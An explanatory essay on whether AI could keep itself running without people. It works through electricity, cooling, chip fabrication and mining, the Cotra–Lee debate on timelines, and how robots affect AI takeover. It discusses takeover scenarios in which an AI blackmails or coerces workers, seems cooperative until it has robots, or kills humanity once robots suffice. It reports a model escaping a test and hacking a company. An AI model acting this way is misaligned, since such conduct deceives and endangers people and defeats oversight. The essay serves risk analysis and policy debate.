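Robots need magnets and gearboxes, and the AI that controls them needs electricity, cooling and a supply of new chips. People still do much of the work needed to supply all of these. In *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026), a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, plus the chips, factories, power plants and robots they rely on, that could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

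### Why being better at desk work isn't enough

Most definitions of advanced AI compare it with human workers. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that does most economically valuable work better than people do, while Wikipedia's definition covers only cognitive tasks. An AI system that met Wikipedia's definition could still need people to keep its power on, and could shut down within days without them.

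Self-sufficiency also depends on where companies have put AI to work. Suppose AI could run every power plant through robots, but power companies still used people. If those people died, the electricity might fail before the AI could build enough robots to replace them. Cotra doubts that such a gap between what AI can do and what companies use it for would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their work and could take over suppliers that lagged behind. This is more plausible for AI companies, which already try to automate their own research, than for mines and electricity grids.

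The AI would have to keep its existing equipment working and eventually build more. Cotra points out that it could at first run more copies of itself on the same chips by shrinking its models. Once shrinking them no longer helped, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources to house and power the chips.

In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures automation by how much output an industry would lose without its human workers. Farming would lose 100%, even with good tractors. She calls an industry's machines adequate once the loss is less than 100%, even if they produce very little alone. Machines reach parity when removing them would reduce output more than removing the people would, and supremacy when output would rise without people. To be self-sufficient, AI needs adequate machines in every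 industry it relies on at the same time, producing enough to replace whatever wears out, but it doesn't need supremacy.

### Electricity and fuel

Data centres have batteries and generators for short power cuts. These kept many data centres in Spain and Portugal online when both countries' grids failed on 28 April 2025, according to Upsite's *Without Energy There is No AI*, a blog post from a supplier to data centres. But generators usually run out of fuel within days. Communications may fail sooner, since most telecom sites have batteries for four to eight hours, according to Practical Engineering (2022). A data centre that lost its connections could keep computing but couldn't direct robots anywhere else.

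The Iberian blackout is a well-documented example of what people do on a modern grid. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes it to many interacting faults that made voltage rise quickly and generators disconnect one after another. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the collapse took less than 90 seconds and cut off power to more than 50 million people. Automatic equipment disconnected Spain and Portugal in time to protect the rest of Europe's grid.

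People mattered more before and after those 90 seconds. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says it made its usual daily calculations to keep the network within its technical limits, assuming that every power plant would meet its obligations. The expert panel found that several hadn't. According to pv magazine, the panel also found that operators switched important voltage-control equipment by hand, which slowed their response.

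Restarting the grid took much longer. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that can start alone, build small working networks around them and then join these together. Spain had eight such networks by 15:30, after some failed attempts, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was fully working again after nearly 12 hours and Spain's after about 15 and a half. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that operators also had trouble communicating with each other and with large customers.

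The panel wants automation to replace manual switching, so people are needed for part of the work only because the equipment is old. Recovering from an unfamiliar failure will be harder to automate.

How long a grid would last unattended depends on how long each power station can run alone and how many failures the network can absorb, as The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* explains. Suppose a country has 200 large power stations, and each one develops a fault that only a person can fix every 1,000 hours on average. One station would drop out every five hours, and a tenth would be offline in about four days. Coal stations might stop sooner, because they need people to keep the coal moving. Solar panels, wind turbines and dams need no fuel, so a data centre with its own solar farm and batteries could outlast the grid until an essential part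 broke.

### Cooling and replacement parts

Pumps, fans and chillers run automatically, but a data centre overheats quickly if they stop. A 1,000-square-metre hall with a 5-metre ceiling holds about 6 tonnes of air. If its servers give off 1 megawatt of heat, the air warms by roughly 1°C every six seconds, or 20°C in two minutes. Walls and equipment would absorb some of the heat, but the servers would still have to shut down within minutes.

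Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water. If a 1-gigawatt centre got rid of all its heat this way, it would need:

1 billion watts ÷ 2.4 million joules per litre = about 417 litres a second, or 9.5 million gallons a day

*Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), an International Monetary Fund article, gives a similar figure of "millions of gallons a day". It also reports that two-thirds of new American data centres since 2022 are in places short of water, and that the power plants supplying data centres use far more water than the centres do. A data centre that uses this much water depends on the people who run the local waterworks. It also needs its own staff to clean filters, fix leaks and replace worn pumps. Without them, cooling would probably fail within weeks or months, even if the water kept coming.

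Chips fail more gradually. If 5% failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years, and software can move jobs away from the broken ones. Power equipment is a bigger problem, because one fault can stop thousands of chips. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) explains that training a model uses all the chips in unison, so within seconds demand can rise or fall by as much as a town consumes. These repeated swings damage equipment, so an AI without people would need spare parts for its power supply well before it ran out of chips.

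### Inside a chip plant

Taiwan's TSMC is the world's leading manufacturer of AI chips. Most companies that design these chips have TSMC make them rather than try to reproduce its know-how, according to Epoch AI.

TSMC's plants are already among the most automated factories in the world. Its annual report for 2025 describes AI-based software that decides which machine handles which wafer next, and a system that carries wafers between machines. Its *2024 Annual Report* also lists machine tuning, process control, fault diagnosis and inspection as uses of AI. According to Zafar's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*, a TSMC executive said in 2021 that only equipment engineers had needed to be on site during the pandemic, while others could supervise remotely.

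TSMC nevertheless had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, including 24,917 technicians and 44,690 professionals. The number of professionals rose by 10% that year and the number of technicians by only 2%, while revenue rose by 32%. Higher prices may explain some of the faster growth in revenue, but TSMC evidently needs fewer technicians for each dollar of chips it sells.

Much of the remaining manual work is maintenance. Lam Research, an equipment maker, sells a mobile robot called Dextro that maintains 50 to 100 processing chambers needing attention every month, according to Notebookcheck. Technicians still control it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*. Zafar says a TSMC plant has 2,000 to 5,000 machines. If each needed servicing once a month, staff would have to service 67 to 167 a day, and after a month without staff every machine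 would be overdue. Production would probably stop within days or weeks, although existing data centres could run for years on the chips they already had.

### Mining, transport and the whole chain

A chip plant also needs constant deliveries. TSMC lists 25 major suppliers of wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases and polishing supplies, and these companies have suppliers of their own, going back to mines. Some mines already use driverless trucks, but people still repair the trucks, maintain the crushers and load ships. If deliveries stopped, factories would probably run short within weeks or months.

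No modern system of this size has ever run unattended, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Link | What people do now | What machines do now | Time to failure without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Plan output, supply some fuels, make repairs, restart after a blackout | Protective switching and second-by-second control | Days, possibly less |
| Backup power | Refuel and service generators | Start up when the grid fails | Hours to days |
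| Cooling | Clean filters, fix leaks, replace pumps | Control temperature and flow | Weeks to months, or minutes if the pumps stop |
| Replacement parts | Swap failed chips, cables and power equipment | Detect faults and move jobs to working chips | Months to years |
| Chip fabrication | Service machines, solve new problems | Move wafers, schedule work, inspect chips | Days to weeks |
| Mining and transport | Repair machinery, load and unload | Some digging, hauling and sorting | Weeks to months |

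### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not to arrive within ten. Timothy B. Lee considers 20 years the earliest plausible date. In a debate with Cotra, he gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never arriving, with a median of 50 years.

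They disagree much less about how soon AI will have the necessary mental abilities. Cotra recalls Lee writing that he wouldn't be surprised if that happened within ten years. Most of the forty-year gap comes from what they expect to happen after that.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robot bodies. Cotra expects better software to make existing designs useful, while Lee expects durable, easily repaired bodies to take much longer. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Human hands, which heal after a cut, may have similar advantages over steel and plastic. Cotra replies that AI might bypass humanoids. Superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratory research until it had tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard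 to give this a very low probability. However, nobody has built anything like these machines, so the possibility is weak support for a date within ten years.

Lee also thinks too many physical jobs are rare and scattered. If a chip plant needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when a machine jams. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, pointed out that companies have less reason to automate obscure suppliers than chip plants. General-purpose robots would partly solve that problem too, because nobody would have to develop a new machine for each supplier.

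#### What chip workers know but haven't written down

Lee's other reason is tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but haven't recorded. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

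Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that AI may also become good at working things out by trial and error. Lee isn't sure it would be profitable, since a plant that replaced its workers would save their wages but might not make chips any faster. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more plants, since TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet demand. TSMC built or converted nine plant phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. TSMC's annual report says that digital tools help it meet staffing needs as it expands, which supports Cotra's view that chipmakers have an incentive to automate.

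The report is less clear about how much knowledge is still not written down. TSMC employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and the company is turning years of manufacturing experience into standard software processes. AI could learn from both. But TSMC's training model attributes 70% of learning to on-the-job experience and only 10% to formal teaching. That split is a common management rule of thumb rather than a measurement, so it is weak evidence for Lee's claim.

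#### Which disagreements someone could check

| Question | Possible test | Result that would favour Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Are robot bodies good enough? | Skilled operators use teleoperated robots for a month of repairs at a chip plant | They complete nearly all of them |
| How long do the bodies last? | Companies publish repair records for large fleets | Robots run for months between repairs |
| How many jobs are rare and scattered? | Researchers log every manual job at a sample of mines, substations and data centres for a year | Few jobs need a person there at once |
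| How much knowledge is tacit? | Newcomers service chip machines with AI instructions through a headset | They soon match experienced technicians |

Nobody can test how quickly a future superintelligence would invent new technology, or how readily companies would give it control of their plants.

The two also watch for different signs. Cotra wants a map of which tasks in the whole chain people still do, and would count any machine that takes one over. Lee watches humanoids, because he expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would therefore suggest to him that people remain essential. Wheeled robots that could do the same range of jobs as humanoids should change his mind just as much, because his argument depends on how general a robot is.

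### AI kept running by directed people

Cotra also describes an easier milestone, in which AI keeps itself running by directing untrained workers through cameras and earpieces, much as in Shulman's scenario. She asked Lee whether a thousand such workers could sustain an AI population, and he thought it would take tens of millions. He agreed that AI-directed labour could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

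Cotra then explained that she meant a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots. Lee still thought that was too few, but didn't know whether the right number was millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She thinks the number matters for takeover scenarios because thousands of people would be far easier to coerce or recruit than millions.

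This milestone needs no new robots, so it could arrive soon after AI becomes good enough at giving instructions. When AI directs the workers, they no longer need scarce expertise, but the amount of physical work stays the same. A novice taking instructions through an earpiece might be able to replace a pump, but a person still has to be there to do it.

### Counting the people AI depends on

Neither Cotra nor Lee claims to have counted. A rough total can come from spending, because the money that customers pay for AI and its equipment ends up as wages, profits and taxes somewhere along the chain:

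people = yearly spending on AI ÷ value that each worker adds in a year

If spending were $1 trillion a year and the average worker added $50,000 of value, it would take 20 million workers, which matches Cotra's guess. At $200,000 per worker, it would take 5 million. Chip plants need few workers relative to their revenue, which is about $1.3 million per employee at TSMC, while some mines need many.

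A proper count would require going through the chain site by site. Most power stations, mines and ports also serve other customers, so researchers would need to estimate how many of the workers there AI requires. The count would have to include contractors, such as the more than 1,800 outside security staff TSMC uses, and leave out people whose work AI could do without, such as sales staff. Researchers would also have to decide whether to include those who feed and house the rest. The count would need a time limit too, since an AI population that had to last only a week would need power workers but no miners.

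A smaller number of robots could replace these people. A week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers about 40, so one robot running all the time at human speed does the work of 4.2 people. Replacing 20 million people would take about 4.8 million such robots, or about 12 million if they worked at half human speed and were out of service a fifth of the time. If each of the 12 million lasted five years, 2.4 million would need replacing every year. That is nearly five times as many humanoids as the world's current output of gearboxes could supply.

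Twelve million is well short of workforce scale and less than half of the 26 million humanoids that Bank of America forecasts will be in use in 2035. If Cotra's guess is about right, the number of robots may be a smaller obstacle than whether they can do every job in the chain.

The last few jobs could keep a surprising number of people employed. If robots and AI did 99% of the work of 20 million people, 200,000 would remain, and getting down to 2,000 would require 99.99%. Lee's scattered tasks make this harder. Suppose the chain has 50,000 sites, and each needs one person present at all times for the faults that robots can't fix:

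50,000 sites × 4.2 people = 210,000 people

If one travelling worker on each shift could cover 20 sites, the number of workers needed would fall to about 10,500. For AI to get by with only thousands of people, either most faults would have to wait until someone arrived, without causing serious problems, or robots on site would have to fix nearly all of them.

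## How robots change the feasibility of an AI takeover

An AI that still needed thousands of people to repair its equipment couldn't survive without humans, but it might be able to take control of them. "Takeover" can mean at least three outcomes, which require very different amounts of machinery, and people who disagree about how much robots matter often have different outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | Physical work it requires | Who could do the work |
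|---|---|---|
| Gaining political or economic control | Keeping data centres running | People doing their ordinary jobs |
| Keeping control when people resist | Also guarding and repairing power stations, data centres and weapons | Robots, or people acting out of loyalty, for pay or under threat |
| Surviving after every human is dead | Every job from mining to chipmaking | Only machines |

*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which an AI has when people can't stop it from achieving its goals. An AI that advises presidents doesn't have this advantage if they could switch off the data centre it runs in.

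### Why robots might set an earliest date

An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, so one that wanted to survive would have to wait until machines could do the work of the people it depends on. By this argument, the earliest date at which it could kill everyone and survive depends on when there are enough capable robots.

Cotra's guess that AI needs tens of millions of people roughly implies that 12 million robots could replace them. If so, Bank of America's forecast suggests this could happen in 2034. A demand shock at the end of 2027 could bring it forward to 2031 or 2032. Both estimates assume that robots can do every job these people do, which is far beyond anything robots have demonstrated, so the true date is probably later.

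In an earlier essay for Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee argued that a rogue AI would start without manpower, infrastructure or natural resources, and that intelligence alone can't replace them. Replying to readers, he discussed a claim by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, that AI systems could "develop enough military technology and equipment to overpower civilization." Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million digital workers, and asked what it would do next.

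Lee concluded that if an AI tried to arm itself in secret, governments would notice and stop it long before it became a global threat. Any large factory would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Recruits would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. Building on a remote island would require ports and an airport first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

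The limited supply of parts supports Lee's argument. A trillion dollars would pay for 20 million robots at $50,000 each, but the world makes enough gearboxes for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. His argument is strong against the possibility of a secret robot army, but much weaker if companies and governments build the robots openly because they want them.

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, thinks a robot army would be a poor plan because an AI would have simpler and cheaper ways to fight than manufacturing humanoid soldiers. In *Domination*, he calls the idea of a robot army the "Skynet fallacy", after the AI in the *Terminator* films. He may be right, but an AI that wanted to outlive humanity would still need robots, mainly to do the work of electricians and mechanics.

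The argument also assumes that the AI wants to survive and understands what it depends on. A shortage of robots offers less protection against an AI that overestimates its robots, or whose goal doesn't require it to keep existing, because such an AI might kill people long before machines could replace them.

### People could do the work first

An AI could gain control while people still did the physical work, then have them build the robots. One of Lee's readers pointed out that people can already earn money online and hire workers in cities they will never visit. The reader added that an AI barred by law from spending money could hack someone's email and blackmail them. A reader commenting on a later Understanding AI essay imagined millions of copies of an AI working towards one goal and paying or persuading people to do physical tasks for them.

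The workers might not know who they were working for. Another reader gave the example of Amazon's warehouse staff, who pack whatever the software assigns them. Lee said the examples were good but couldn't see how an AI would get from traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to ruling the world.

Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others. People already take paid work from strangers online, and software directs many of them. AI systems have also broken into computers without permission. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to escape a test and hack the company Hugging Face. But hacking a company falls far short of taking political control, and there is hardly any evidence that millions of people would keep working for an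 AI they knew was hostile.

They might never have to make that choice. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, considers AI control of the power grid, the financial system and the internet. It recommends asking what will happen if present trends continue, without assuming "convenient miracles on behalf of humanity". If they do continue, companies will probably give AI more control over these systems because it saves them money. TSMC already lets software decide which machine handles which wafer.

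Lee agrees that this would be dangerous. He told a reader that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He mainly disputes the idea that an AI starting with nothing could suddenly take over.

An AI that relied on people would still be vulnerable, since they could stop working or damage its equipment. It could take over one country and build robots there, but other countries might attack before it finished. These risks make it harder for an AI to keep control than to gain it, and give it a strong reason to seem cooperative until it has enough robots.

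### Could a few surviving machines rebuild?

Some people who worry about AI takeover think an AI would need very few robots. Suppose everyone died and left behind one very capable AI, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from empty buildings and build crude copies of themselves from scrap. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips for decades, so the AI would have plenty of time. It could also make new chips with slower, simpler machines than today's factories use, because it wouldn't have to compete on price.

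The usual objection is that everything the robots used would decay without human industry, and each robot built from scrap might be worse than the one that built it. The failure of the grid matters much less to machines with their own solar panels. Wear is a bigger problem, because the robot population grows only if each robot builds more than one working replacement before it breaks:

replacements per robot = working life ÷ robot-hours needed to build one

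If a robot lasts 2,000 hours and building another takes 3,000 robot-hours, each robot produces two-thirds of a replacement. A thousand robots would become about 667, then 444, and eventually none. If building one took 1,000 robot-hours, the robot population would double with each generation. Nobody has measured the lifespan or build time for robots working from scrap, and no robot today can build another one unaided.

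The plan also needs very efficient AI. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model uses up to five data-centre chips to control one robot, including those for its image generator. At about 700 watts each, five chips running around the clock would draw 3.5 kilowatts. A 5-kilowatt rooftop solar array averages less than 1 kilowatt over a day and night, so one robot would need about four such arrays for its computing alone. The AI would also have to plan the recovery of an industrial economy, which π0.7 can't do.

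Future AI may need far fewer chips, so rebuilding from a small stock might be possible. But it would be very risky for an AI that could wait a few years for more robots. The risk would fall as robots spread, because there would be more machines to salvage and more spare parts.

### Technology that might replace robots

An AI could avoid waiting for robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines, which Cotra thinks nobody can rule out. Bacteria copy themselves from common materials, so the basic idea doesn't violate any law of physics.

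The strongest objection is that new technology can take years to develop and mass-produce. *Contra EY*, a reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that quick successes such as Moderna's COVID vaccine are misleading. Moderna made its first batch 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but it was building on decades of earlier work. The Wright brothers had little to build on and took four years to make a working aeroplane, and mass manufacture took another 23.

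If self-copying machines took those 27 years, robots would probably arrive first. If superintelligence made the work ten times faster, the machines would take less than three years. Physical experiments limit the speedup, since even a million AIs designing a rocket would have to test it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* suggests that nanotechnology and superhuman manipulation, which writers often cite with little detail as routes to takeover, may both run into physical limits.

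*Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that fairly straightforward advances in drones, cyberweapons, biological weapons and robots would be enough for an AI takeover, without any exotic inventions. Because that list includes robots, the paper doesn't offer a way for an AI to survive without them.

| Way around the need for robots | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Take control first and let people build the robots | Companies already give software control of important systems | People could still stop cooperating |
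| Hire, persuade or threaten people | People take paid work from strangers online | Little evidence that it would work on millions of people |
| Rebuild from a few surviving machines | Solar panels and chips last for decades | No robot can build another one unaided |
| Invent self-copying machines | Bacteria copy themselves | New technology usually takes years of experiments |

None of these gives an AI a proven way to outlive humanity soon without many robots, but the first two make robots much less important for gaining control.

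### How published scenarios use robots

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known scenario that includes a robot build-up. In one of its two endings, an American company keeps developing an AI called Agent-5 despite warnings that it can't be trusted.

| Date in the scenario | What the AI can do | Who does the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | Influence politicians and officials, but not safely attempt a coup | People |
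| Mid-2028 | Win a role in the armed forces and direct new factories | People, following instructions through smartphones and special glasses |
| End of 2028 | Have a million new robots built each month | People and robots |
| Late 2029 | Overpower humanity if it chose to | Mostly robots |
| Mid-2030 | Kill nearly everyone with biological weapons | Robots |

In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control, and the robot build-up hasn't begun by then. Agent-5 gains influence through good advice and ordinary lobbying. It doesn't attempt a coup because people could probably still "pull the plug", but by the time it has robots, few people want to shut it down.

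The political part of the plot could happen in much the same way without robots, but the ending requires them, because an AI that killed everyone in 2028 would otherwise lose the workers who kept it running. In its summary, AI Futures Project says the AI acts only once factories have built enough robots.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, which is above the 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030. The comparison isn't exact, because the scenario includes many kinds of robot and has a superintelligence managing the factories. If output then doubled every year, factories would add more than 30 million robots by mid-2030, which could easily do the work of 20 million people if they were capable enough. The numbers are consistent with the scenario's ending, but the build-up depends on superintelligence making industry expand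 much faster than it ever has.

Kokotajlo already thinks the scenario's dates look early. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research, about a year later than in the scenario.

*A 2032 takeoff story* starts more slowly. In 2028–2030, its household robots are about as reliable and widespread as Waymo's taxis were in 2025: they work well, but few people have one. China is ahead of the United States in robots by a factor of five, but behind by the same factor in computing power. An AI at that stage would have to rely on people for almost all physical work.

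In the AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the order is reversed, and robots become widespread before superintelligence arrives. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and AI and robots take over most work in the meantime. Robots build new apartment buildings, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

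In Plan A, superintelligence would arrive in a world that already had enough robots to run without most human workers. The plan gives up whatever protection a shortage of robots provides and relies on the extra decade to make AI trustworthy. Kokotajlo thinks AI that matches top human experts could probably work out how to do that if countries carried out the plan very well, but he still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%.

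### How robots weaken people's power to refuse

People can resist an employer by going on strike and a government by refusing to enforce its orders, but both depend on those people being hard to replace. Cotra measures automation by the share of output an industry would lose without its human workers. That share also indicates how much power a strike has, from stopping all production when the loss would be 100% to achieving nothing when machines do so well that output would rise without people.

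Soldiers and police officers matter even more, because they can refuse a government's order to fire on a crowd. Whether a robot obeys depends on who controls its software. In *AI 2027*, American commanders reluctantly take people out of decisions about weapons because Agent-5 convinces them that China is building terrifying weapons of its own. Chinese AI makes the same argument to Beijing about the United States. Each government hands over control of its army out of fear of the other, so the AI doesn't have to seize it.

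The same robots could help a person take over, even if the AI controlling them does exactly what its owner wants. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a president couldn't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator, because they are little use in political struggles at home, but that superintelligence would be extremely useful for this. The AI Futures Project adds that a ruler with fully loyal AI could ignore the law, the public and even former allies. With robots, that AI could also use physical force on the ruler's behalf.

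Robots that people buy for ordinary work could also be turned against them. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of a hostile government, a criminal group or an AI acting on its own. The paper's greatest concern is AI with general human-level abilities in robots that move well, have skilled hands and carry their own computers. It adds that after a large attack there might be too few people trained to repair the damage, because robots had taken over those jobs.

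The risk depends partly on how many robots share the same software. AgiBot shipped about 43% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, so a flaw in one company's system could affect a large share of all humanoids. The danger from humanoids is small for now because there are still few of them and some overheat within minutes. Vermeer and colleagues also count drones and self-driving cars, which are already more numerous and can do more damage.

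Depending on robots could make it hard to switch them off. If robots ran the farms, power stations and hospitals, switching them all off would hurt people as much as it hurt the AI. People depend on electricity in the same way today, but they can still repair the grid themselves. They would lose that ability if robots did all the repairs for a generation.

Robots could make a takeover easier well before AI is self-sufficient, mainly by letting companies and armies replace enough people that the rest can't bring the system to a halt. There is no direct evidence yet of how large a share that is, and it would differ between countries.

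### Proposals to limit or track robots

One of Lee's readers suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Another proposed a milder rule under which repair robots could take orders only from an operator on site, not over the internet, and each operator could control up to ten robots.

The milder rule would be cheap at first. In the earlier cost example, an hour of robot work costs $9.20, of which $2.50 pays for one supervisor per ten robots. But if robots became as cheap as Todd expects, at about $0.80 an hour, the same supervision would roughly quadruple the cost. Companies would therefore have the strongest reason to break the rule just as robots became capable enough for it to matter.

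The reader who proposed the ban replied that inspectors could see how dexterous a robot was but would struggle to tell whether it had a hidden wireless connection. Dexterity is only partly visible, though, because it also depends on software. Two-jaw grippers can fold laundry if their software is good enough, so a ban on elaborate hands would leave many capable robots on the market. Either rule would also need support from nearly every country that makes robots, although China dominates the supply chain, so its participation alone would achieve much of the effect.

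Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialised machines, requiring set levels of security and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They admit that a government could impose few, if any, broad limits without harming its economy. Specialised robots would be much less useful to a hostile AI, but buyers want general-purpose robots because they can do many jobs. Requiring secure software seems the easiest measure to defend, since customers would benefit even if no AI ever turned hostile, but it wouldn't help if the AI already had legitimate control of the robots.

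Plan A, a proposal that Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026, would limit AI through its computing power. Countries would issue tradable permits for computing power to cap growth at one doubling a year. Inspectors could check compliance because about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres. Robots would be much harder to count once they were spread across millions of workplaces, although inspectors could monitor the few companies that make their gearboxes.

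Even one doubling a year would take the number of robots from 3 million in 2030 to about 3 billion in 2040. Plan A also calls for countries to destroy the data centres they built under the agreement if it collapses, so that nobody could use the extra computing power to race ahead. This step doesn't cover robots, so they would still be available to whoever won the race.

Cotra and Lee propose tracking how many people AI systems need. This wouldn't restrict anything, but governments could use the number as a warning and agree in advance what they would do when it passed each level. The number would not show whether an AI controlled the people it needed, even if it needed millions. Governments would therefore also have to track how many soldiers, police officers and essential workers could still refuse an order and make a difference by refusing.
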